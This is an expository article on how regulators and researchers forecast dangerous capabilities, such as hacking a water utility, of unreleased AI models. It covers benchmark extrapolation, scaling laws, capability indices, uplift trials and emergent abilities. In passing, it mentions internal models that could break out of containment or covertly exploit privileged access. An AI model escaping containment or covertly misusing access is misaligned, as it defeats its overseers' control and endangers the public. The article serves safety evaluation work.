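# Inferring latent dangerous capabilities of unreleased AI models from evaluations of earlier models

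## What is inferred, about which models, and from what evidence

Evaluators, regulators and researchers often have to judge what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do before they can test it. The developer may let only its own staff use the model, or may not have trained it yet. Outsiders then infer its capabilities from test results for earlier models and for similar models from other companies, trends across many models, and whatever the developer discloses. Most of these inferences concern *dangerous capabilities*, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, including cyberattack, the acquisition of weapons, persuasion, and the building of further AI systems. Developers do not design such abilities one by one, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024) observed in *Declare and Justify*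 that developers can learn what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to show this.

Suppose a developer has trained but not released a new model, B. The developer's previous model, A, is public. Outside testers gave A 100 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed computer system to retrieve hidden text, and A solved 40. A regulator wants to know whether B would enable a person with technical training but no security background to attack a water utility. A's results are evidence on that question, but far from enough to answer it.

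An *evaluation* is a structured test of a model. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so that results can be compared across models and testers. The 100 exercises would be a benchmark. Scores depend partly on *elicitation*, which means getting a model to perform its best through prompts, software tools, extra computation or further training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes in its description of an evaluation both the exact version of the system and its operational context, meaning the means of access, settings, tools and computing budget. "A solved 40" is shorthand for a result in one such context. Scores like this have practical consequences because of *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which a developer's own policy, or a law, requires stronger safeguards.

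Another common measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, maintains the best-known series. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run each model on software and machine-learning tasks and rate each task by how long a human needs to complete it. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person four hours, though the model may finish them much faster.

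### Capability as success when trying

If A fails an exercise, it may lack the skill, the testers may have phrased the request badly, or A may have refused because its developer trained it to decline hacking requests. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) applies ideas from the philosophy of human ability to this problem. On its account, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions (prompts, tools, sampling settings) in which its tries at X reliably succeed across many instances of the task. An output counts as a try at X when aiming at X is the best explanation of that output, so the account does not assume that the model has a will.

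The condition about trying keeps refusals from counting as inability and excludes success by coincidence. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding anything. Harding and Sharadin's check is to alter the input. If the model is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its output, but rewording the question should not. The same check works for A. If the testers move the flaw to another part of the program, A's attack should target the new location. If they only rename the variables, the attack should stay the same. A model that had memorised a published solution would probably fail when the flaw moved.

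A *latent capability* is one that a model has but that ordinary use and testing to date have not shown. The idea rests on an older distinction from linguistics and cognitive science between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. Bad lighting can stop an expert from spotting a forged vase, even though the expert still has the skill. Likewise, the prompt or tools a model is given can keep it from showing a capability it has.

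Harding and Sharadin concede that the account has trouble with a model that could be trained so thoroughly that it never tries to do the harmful thing under any prompt. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would hesitate to say that it can do it. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting only actions that the model has some real likelihood of taking. In practice, training is still some way from being that thorough, since anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can usually train the refusals away. Harding and Sharadin treat the retrained model as a new one, but they accept that when a little further training brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model had it.

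They also distinguish a model's general ability from its ability in a particular deployment. A perfect filter on a model's outputs would remove the deployed system's ability to do harm without changing the model's own ability. So the product that outsiders test and the version that a developer's staff use can behave quite differently even though they run on the same underlying model.

### Three situations behind the word "unreleased"

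There is no direct evidence about a model before it is trained, but Shevlane and colleagues describe two sources that its developer can study in advance: models from previous training runs, and experimental models built on the way to the new one. Outsiders usually see only the released models from earlier runs. They also have to guess how the new model will be trained, which matters because better algorithms or data can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Once training is under way, the developer can test the unfinished model at regular intervals, which gives it evidence that outside forecasters lack.

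When outsiders have tested a finished model, what can be inferred from the results depends largely on the access they had. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the shallowest, black-box access, testers send inputs and read outputs. With deeper access, they may get a version of the model without trained refusals, switch off the filters around it, and read its written reasoning, which helps them tell a refusal from a real limit. Some testers can also train the model on data they choose or intervene on its internal activity. If testers spent a week with B through an ordinary chat window and failed to get an attack out of it, they would learn something about how hard it is to elicit one through that interface, but little about what B is capable of.

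The developer of a model in internal use may well have good evidence about it, since staff may have worked with it for months. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) sets out what a developer could disclose about such a model: benchmark results, experts' judgements of its usefulness for dangerous tasks, its ability to exploit privileged access covertly, and how much of its reasoning people can read. Without such disclosures, outsiders rely on indirect signs. Independent measurements rarely help, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers public models, some only after a delay, and omits certain releases. A model kept in-house can still cause harm. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart mention the theft of poorly secured models and models able to break out of their containment.

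### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The regulator's advisers might report that B has the capability, that it probably does, that it does not, or that they cannot rule it out. These conclusions require different kinds of evidence, though they can sound like different degrees of alarm.

The claim that B has the capability is an *existence claim*, which success in a test can directly support. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task conclusively establishes that a model has the capability, and so sets a lower bound on what it can do. "Conclusively" is a little too strong, because a model may have memorised the answer or guessed it, but repeated success on new variants of the task leaves little doubt. Getting this evidence requires running B. Advisers who have only A's results can say at most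 that B *probably* has the capability, which is a reasonable claim if they attach a probability to it and revise it as evidence comes in.

The claim that B lacks the capability is an *upper-bound claim*, because it states a level that B's ability does not exceed. Barnett and Thiergart argue that behavioural tests cannot establish such a claim, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of one class of software flaw, and 71% with better supporting software. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the usual version of the point, that a finding that a model lacks a capability is only as reliable as the effort made to elicit it. *Expanding External Access* is more optimistic, and treats training on custom data as a route to more reliable upper bounds.

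The two positions are closer than they look, because Barnett and Thiergart accept that for human misuse, testers only need to get more out of the model than the attackers they have in mind could, not find its absolute limit. They doubted that evaluations in 2024 managed even this. Testing can in principle support the claim that B will not help a given kind of attacker who puts in a given amount of effort, but not the claim that B lacks the capability altogether.

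"We cannot rule it out" describes the evidence and leaves open whether B has the capability. Advisers who had done no testing could truthfully say it, so its weight depends on how hard somebody tried to rule the capability out. Suppose the advisers initially think there is a 30% chance that B has the capability, and that a careless test would detect it, if present, 60% of the time and a thorough test 95% of the time, with no false alarms from either. After a negative result, the probability is still about 15% if the test was careless (0.3 × 0.4 divided by (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7)), but about 2% if it was thorough. The advisers could use the same sentence in both cases. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all used wording of this kind in 2025 about biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models, and the wording alone does not show how much work went into the tests.

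### From one model's score to another model's harm

Using A's results on the 40 exercises to predict whether B could attack the water utility takes three inferences, any one of which can be wrong even if the other two are right. The first is from A's score to A's real ability, the second is from A to B, and the third is from exercises to actual attacks.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is already an inference, although testers usually present it as a measurement. The common practice of averaging right and wrong answers borrows, mostly without saying so, a theory from early twentieth-century psychometrics. An observed score is true ability plus error, and the errors average out to zero and are unrelated to ability. On that theory A's 40% carries a margin of roughly ten percentage points either way, and 10,000 exercises would shrink the margin to one point.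 Jo and Wilson object that AI models do not err in this random fashion. They write the result on test item *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is ability on the item and εᵢ is chance. The terms between them stand for systematic shifts: s for the wording of the item, r for settings such as the randomness of sampling, g for context such as standing instructions to the model, and the dots for anything else of the kind. More exercises average away the chance errors, but they do nothing about a standing instruction that makes A cautious and drags down every result. If A met the solutions in its training data, the score errs on the high side, and again a longer test of the same sort would not reveal it.

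A's 60 failures are also hard to interpret. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, studied this problem in much simpler systems, 68 programs that had competed to find rewards in a simulated arena. A program that misses the reward may see badly or navigate badly, and one failure isn't enough to tell which. They estimated each ability separately by comparing results on 69 tasks that demanded the two in different amounts, and found that some programs of middling strength were noticeably better at one than the other. Similarly, A may have missed the flaws, or found them but been unable to write a working attack. This matters for B, because a new tool or extra training that supplies one missing ability could turn many failures into successes at once.

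Time-horizon estimates are also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) put their usual error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. It could not tell whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Two months later, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

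Even if the testers knew A's ability exactly, B is a different model and its ability could differ. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart write that a forecaster would need to track changes in training compute, architecture, data quality, training set-up and other algorithmic details from one model to the next. The forecaster would then need a reliable rule for predicting abilities from those inputs. Outsiders may not know any of the inputs for B with confidence. Its developer might have trained B heavily on security work, in which case A's score would greatly understate B's ability. Or the developer might have removed security material from the training data, in which case B could be better than A at nearly everything except security work.

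Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the step from exercises to harm most carefully. They start with a risk model, which names an attacker, a kind of harm and a target. They then choose test tasks to represent it, and then set the test conditions. In one of their risk models, a technical non-expert with an AI model's help performs as well as a cybersecurity apprentice when attacking critical national infrastructure, which is close to the regulator's worry about the water utility. Someone arguing that B poses no such risk replaces the claim "B cannot help with this attack" with "B fails these exercises". Goemans and colleagues call this substitution, and they explicitly assume that the exercises represent real conditions.

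Capture-the-flag exercises often differ from real attacks. They contain a flaw planted for the player to find, and usually no defender is watching, so B could solve 80 of the 100 and still fail to break into the utility. The exercises can also understate the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that failure on a test task is reassuring only if the real attack requires success at that task, and B might do badly at the exercises yet write an email that persuades an engineer to hand over a password. Ability also varies a great deal with the kind of work. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight than for its main set of software and research tasks, so a software horizon is weak evidence about what B could do at a utility's control screen.

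Direct access to B would remove only the inference from A to B. The testers would have a score for B, but they would still have to infer B's real ability from that score, and then what that ability could achieve against a defended network. Better elicitation would improve their estimate of B's ability, but it would not make the exercises more like a real water utility.

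## Extrapolating from compute and general capability scores

To predict model B's test score from model A's results, a forecaster needs a rule that relates the score to something already known about B. The longest-studied rules start from *training compute*, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For an ordinary language model, this is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Llama 2 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

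### From compute to error to accuracy

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token, and its error at this task falls in a regular way as compute grows. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write this well-established relation as

log(Eₘ) ≈ β_f · log(Cₘ) + α_f

where Eₘ is the error of model m and Cₘ is its compute. The letter f stands for the model's family, meaning a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. On logarithmic scales the relation is a straight line. If β were −0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about 11%. A developer can train a few small models, fit the two constants, and read off the likely error of a much larger model before paying for it.

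A regulator has little use for a forecast of next-token error, and benchmark accuracy follows a different curve. Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so as compute grows it tends to stay near the floor, climb steeply and then flatten out near the ceiling. Statisticians straighten this S-shape by working with log-odds. If p is the share of tasks a model solves, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39 and 80% has +1.39. Several researchers have found that log-odds rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

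ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b_f · log(Cₘ) + a_f

Both lines have constants that are specific to one model family. Most families contain only three to five models, which gives very few points for extrapolating well beyond them. If B's developer changed the data or the algorithms, B starts a new family, and nobody outside the developer knows its constants.

### Putting different families on one scale

To make up for the shortage of data points, Ruan and colleagues pooled the scores of 77 base models (models that haven't yet been trained to be assistants) from 21 families on eight benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and similar abilities. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on.

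The first component alone explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was close to an average of all eight benchmarks, so a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. The second mostly reflected mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Eight columns of scores could therefore shrink to three numbers per model, Sₘ, with little loss. Compute enters through one equation and the score to be predicted through another:

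Sₘ ≈ θ_f · log(Cₘ) + ν_f

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ β · Sₘ + α

The constants in the upper equation differ between families, because some developers get more ability out of the same compute. Within a family, compute accounted for over 90% of the variation in the first component. The constants in the lower equation are the same for every family, so two models with the same S should do equally well on a new task, even if one took ten times as much compute to train.

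To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones. The components predicted these scores clearly better than compute did, including on some tasks where earlier researchers had thought ability appeared suddenly. They also published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the curves predicted their scores well. There is less evidence for agents, models that take many actions in a row with software tools, as a hacker would. Ruan and colleagues accurately predicted GPT-4's results on two agent benchmarks from much weaker models, but they checked their predictions against only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

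S comes from the model's own benchmark scores, so for an unreleased model B the method is useful when somebody has run B on cheap, ordinary benchmarks but not on expensive tests of dangerous capabilities. Developers are often in this position, as are outsiders when the developer publishes the ordinary scores early. A forecaster with no scores for B has to predict S as well.

### Six ways to forecast a leading model

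Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting benchmark scores from either training compute or release date, both of which can be known without running the model. In the one-step methods, they fitted an S-curve relating that input directly to the benchmark score. In the two-step methods, they first used a straight line to predict a general measure of ability, then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from that measure. The measure was either Ruan and colleagues' first component or the chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers.

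They were interested in the frontier, so they fitted the input side only to models that no earlier model (or model using less compute) had beaten. The data covered 38 models and six benchmarks. They split the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the fitting data and repeated the process. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical miss that gives large misses more weight. An error of 0.1 is ten percentage points.

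| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

The best method used only a model's release date and missed by about eight points. Developers use more compute each year and also get better at using it, and the release date reflects both trends while compute reflects only the first. But compute was the better predictor when Pimpale and colleagues predicted scores directly from each input for all models, strong and weak, with an error of 0.102 compared with 0.146 for date. Companies regularly release small, weak models, so the date is informative only about a model already known to be among the best. The regulator could reasonably use the date for B if B is a leading developer's flagship, but shouldn't if B is a cheap model for phones.

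The ranking of the methods is less reliable than the general size of the errors. The backtest covered few frontier models, and some test periods lasted only two months, so it provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year or more ahead. The compute figures also left out computation after the main training run, including what a model uses while answering. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts of future performance had very wide ranges. Their 95% interval for when agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

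Any such forecast also assumes a certain level of elicitation, because it predicts scores under the same elicitation as the tests it was fitted to. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, while the same model solved 62% with the best public set-up. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026, 54% with little elicitation and 87% with a lot.

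### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Both intermediate measures have drawbacks. An Elo rating depends on what users happen to like and on which other models are in the pool. The first component stops being informative once models get nearly everything right on the benchmarks behind it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed an alternative that can keep taking in harder benchmarks, and Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. It gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and relates them by

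score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is the S-curve. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope depends on how varied the tasks are. If they are all about equally hard, the slope is steep and a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them.

A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a chain of shared tests connects them. Benchmarks with no model in common can be compared in a similar way. If an old model took an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new model took the medium one and a hard one, the medium benchmark determines how difficult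 the other two are relative to each other. The calculation doesn't use dates or compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

Only the differences between scores on the scale are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only scores models that have results on at least four benchmarks. It finds that the best score has risen in a fairly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. That month, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to reason this way improved by only about 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and adding 14 points a year gives 161 for June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. The 90% intervals for recent top models extend roughly three points either way, so much of that gap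 could be noise.

The straight-line forecast was much less accurate across the change in training methods. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated the pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A forecaster who had extended the old pace from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April 2024 would have expected a best score of about 145 in June 2026, about 17 points below the actual one. Ho and colleagues ran a similar check from September 2024 and found that the forecast for the following year would also have been too low, though only slightly. They also tried to build a detector for such accelerations. On simulated data, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months under moderate noise, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none.

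The index is also a single number, and models at the same level can differ considerably on a given test. In data published by Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini both had an index of about 144 at their high settings, yet o3 solved 10% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and GPT-5 mini solved 20%. Some of the differences are between companies. Ho and colleagues found that several of Anthropic's Claude models beat their predicted scores on software bugs and fell short on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A regulator who predicted a Claude model's hacking ability from the general index might well guess too low.

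One remedy is an index for a single field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general index of 160. For cyberattack, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. It judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a major advance at this task. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, the model was about seven months ahead of the cyber trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months. A forecast of a model's cyber ability from its date can therefore be off by half a year or more of progress, even with a cyber-specific index.

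Developers may keep their own indices. According to notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version relies mostly on internal benchmarks, and its values are not directly comparable with the public ones. If Anthropic disclosed an internal value for an unreleased model, an outsider could not place it directly on Epoch AI's curves.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A has an index of 157 and solved 40 of the 100 hacking exercises, while its predecessor had an index of 150 and solved 20. B, the developer's new flagship, came half a year after A. If the index rises 14 points a year, B's should be about 164.

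The predecessor's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or log-odds of −1.386. A's 40% is odds of 2 to 3, or log-odds of −0.405. Seven index points therefore added 0.981 to the log-odds, or about 0.14 per point. Seven more points bring B's log-odds to about 0.58, which converts back to 1 / (1 + e^−0.58), or about 64%. A straight line through the raw percentages gives a similar 60%, but it reaches 120% at an index of 185.

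The forecast of 64% is less certain than it looks:

| What changes | Predicted score for B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| The slope from A to B is a quarter lower or higher | 58% to 69% |
| B's index is 161 or 167 | 54% to 73% |
| A's true success rate is 30% or 50% | 42% to 80% |

The last row matters most. The extrapolation magnifies the ten-point margin of error in A's score, because an error in that score shifts both the starting point and the slope. A longer test or fitting the curve to a dozen earlier models instead of two would narrow the range, but neither would account for a change in how B's developer trained it for security work.

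The method works best in the middle of the curve. If the predecessor had solved 1 exercise and A had solved 2, the same arithmetic would forecast 4% for B. If A had solved 4, the forecast would be 15%, so two lucky solutions would nearly quadruple it. Ho and colleagues have the same problem with new, very hard benchmarks. Most models score near zero on these, and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. This is a problem for forecasts of dangerous capabilities, which are most useful while models still mostly fail the relevant tests.

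The calculation also assumes that the curve is S-shaped. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that performance on some tasks levels off early, and on others gets worse as models grow. They used S-curves to predict accuracy on 66 tasks later in a training run. The predictions were off by 3.56 percentage points on average, even though the curves used the true next-token error from that later point. A small neural network they trained to forecast from early results was off by 1.99 points. The S-curves' error was about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. All the models were small, with at most 12 billion weights, so the exact figures may not carry over to a frontier model.

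The neural network did better partly because it had more information. It used accuracy from the first 20% of the training run and detailed records of how well the model predicted individual tokens. Only B's developer would normally have such records.

### The best attainable score

Most of the curves so far estimate how well a typical model of a given size or general ability performs, but for dangerous capabilities the best models matter more. If a hundred variants of similar size average 30% on a hacking benchmark and a few reach 60%, a serious attacker will look for one of those few. If a regulator has set a capability threshold at 50%, a forecast of the average would put the whole group below it, including the models that reach 60%. B itself is also unlikely to be typical, since leading developers put a lot of work into the later stages of training.

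*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this upper edge directly from the scores of about 5,000 existing models and 2,000 newly tested ones on six benchmarks. Most of the models are open-weight. For each benchmark, the paper fits an S-curve for the 0.98 quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of compute should fall at or below. It uses this quantile instead of the single highest score because the highest scores include too many outliers. The fit gives a model one point above the curve 49 times as much weight as a model one point below (0.98 against 0.02), which pushes the curve up to the edge of the data.

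For 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give an attainable score of about 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics. It is more important to know whether such a curve still holds for later models. Zhang and colleagues tested this by fitting the curve to models from one period and checking it against models from the next, over four periods ending in March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models at or below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. That is a good result, but only 2% of models should lie above the curve, so an error of two points could mean that none do or that 4% do.

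In mathematics, attainable scores kept rising, and too many later models scored above the old curve for it to remain accurate. In another fit, the attainable score on the hard mathematics problems for models with 13 billion weights rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which leans heavily on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. An old curve based on model size would have badly underestimated what a small model could eventually do in mathematics.

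Zhang and colleagues' comparison of models before and after their later training suggests why. Before that training, models were already near the attainable level on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, but far below it in mathematics, where better training methods therefore had much more room to raise scores. Hacking may be more like mathematics, because a computer can check whether an attack worked, just as it can check a mathematical answer, and developers can train models extensively on such problems. If so, the attainable level for hacking would keep rising at fixed compute, and a curve fitted last year would be too low. Biological knowledge might behave more like MMLU-Pro, though planning laboratory work takes more than knowledge.

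There are two more reasons not to treat the curve as a ceiling for B. Zhang and colleagues checked it only at amounts of compute that the earlier period already covered, so they tested whether it holds over time, not whether it extends to larger models, and B may well be larger than anything in the data. The curve also describes models that people have already built and tested, and Zhang and colleagues note that a kind of model that is rare in the data could do better with the same compute. The 0.98 quantile is a more cautious planning figure than the average, but it is far from establishing an upper bound for B.

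### From a predicted score to predicted harm

A good prediction of B's score would still leave the regulator to work out what B could help an attacker do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure this by *uplift*, the increase in what a person can do with a model compared with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They define it as a ratio:

U = performance of people with the model / performance of people without it

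A value of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and 5 means that people do five times as well with it. Measuring U takes an experiment with human participants, which can last months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest a regression on benchmark scores (BM):

U ≈ β₁ · BM₁ + β₂ · BM₂ + … + βₙ · BMₙ

Researchers would estimate the coefficients from earlier models that have both benchmark scores and a measured uplift. They would then use a new version's benchmark scores to predict its uplift, and run a new human trial only as a spot check or if the predicted uplift crossed a set level. Each kind of harm would have its own benchmarks. For cyberattacks, these might include general programming and exploit writing.

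The idea is sensible, but there is very little data for it. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public trials contains only nine uplift ratios, spread over four tasks. The task with the most, drafting plans to acquire biological weapons, has four. A regression with four data points can support at most one or two benchmarks as predictors. The ratios are also noisy. Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave an uplift of 2.1 on this task, and a later Anthropic trial gave 1.5 for the same model. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude Opus 4 (2.5) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.7) in the later trial. Trials whose size is public are usually small, with 8 to 25 people in each group.

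A usable data set would need the same task, similar participants and the same amount of practice across perhaps dozens of models, including weak ones. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for three conditions in each trial: people alone, the model alone, and the two together. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the participants contributed anything or just copied the model's answer. They also want enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying uplift, such as a fivefold one. Since no one can ethically run a real attack, the tasks have to be harmless substitutes, and researchers would first have to show that results on a substitute predict results on similar tasks. The suggested standard is for the substitute to explain at least a quarter of the variation, which could still leave most of it unexplained.

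Even with many trials, the regression would work poorly for some of the models that matter most. Benchmark scores tend to rise together, as Ruan and colleagues' first component shows, so it is hard to tell from the data which benchmark drives uplift. This matters little when B is a typical model, but it could cause a large error when B is unusually good at one thing. Also, if people cannot do the task at all without help, the ratio has zero in the denominator and becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably treat this as a warning sign in itself, but a linear regression cannot use an infinite value as data.

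Benchmarks also become less informative as scores approach the maximum. *FrontierCyber*, from the security company Irregular, observes that models now solve a growing share of established hacking tests, which makes it harder to tell how much real-world risk a score implies. If A scores 96% and B scores 98%, the regression will predict almost the same uplift for both, whatever the true difference between them.

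No trend can be fitted yet for the regulator's water utility, because Vaccaro and colleagues' table has no uplift ratio for its only cyber trial. In that trial, 62 volunteers at Meta attempted a hacking challenge, and Meta reported no significant effect.

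## Detecting an ability before it shows in test scores

Curves fitted to test scores are least reliable when the scores are near zero. Suppose the regulator adds a harder test, a simulated break-in with 20 steps, and neither A nor its predecessor ever completes it. Both models score zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A would score zero whether it got stuck at the first step or came close to finishing. Researchers have found several ways to tell such cases apart, and some of these came out of a dispute over whether abilities really appear suddenly.

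### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Extrapolating from the smaller models' results could not have predicted such an ability, because those results were flat. The paper collects dozens of examples. In one, the smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, and performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

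Developers can misread why a model fails a test. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture might be the cause and proposed a different one. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic architecture and about eight times the compute.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many benchmarks give a point only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the answer has L tokens, then

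chance of a fully correct answer ≈ p^L

so a small, steady rise in p can produce a steep rise in the score. The same formula works for a task with L steps. The table applies it to the 20-step break-in, assuming that the steps succeed or fail independently and that one failure ends the attempt.

| Success at each step | Success at all 20 steps | Average number of steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% | 2.3 |
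| 80% | 1.2% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 12% | 7.9 |
| 95% | 36% | 12.2 |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the completion rate for the whole task from about 1% to 36%. At the slope in the worked extrapolation above (0.14 log-odds per index point), that improvement would take about 11 index points, or nine to ten months of progress at the frontier. The weaker model would have a 79% chance of scoring zero in a test of 20 runs, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly in the stronger model.

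Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3 models with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Scores on the longer answers jumped with model size when every digit had to be right, but improved smoothly when the researchers counted the wrong digits in the same outputs. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance under the strict rule. The researchers also found that more than 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match and the other gave a point for ranking the right option first. They also made "abilities" appear suddenly in image models by choosing a harsh enough rule.

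### Where the scoring explanation falls short

The all-or-nothing measure is the relevant one for the water utility, because an attacker who completes 19 of 20 steps has not shut off the water. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about policy in general. It also reports that changing the measure does not always remove the jump. On two standard benchmarks, a jump still appeared in the probability that a model gave to the right answer.

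Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that missing partial credit can't explain jumps on multiple-choice questions, where there are no steps to give credit for. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why these questions are so hard to forecast. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, it answers correctly. If it puts 50% on one wrong option, it gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and these can vary by several orders of magnitude between models that give the right answer the same probability.

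They measured how much this matters with five model families and twelve benchmarks. On a set of difficult school science questions, the probability that models assigned to the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. When they measured that probability relative to the other listed options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relation further. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore the predictability, which shows that a smooth curve can still be hard to predict.

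In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a simple, steady relation between next-token error and performance on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance jumped, fell, rose and fell, varied erratically or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. Performance on one common-sense benchmark went up and down with scale in one research group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, although the two groups had used some of the same training text.

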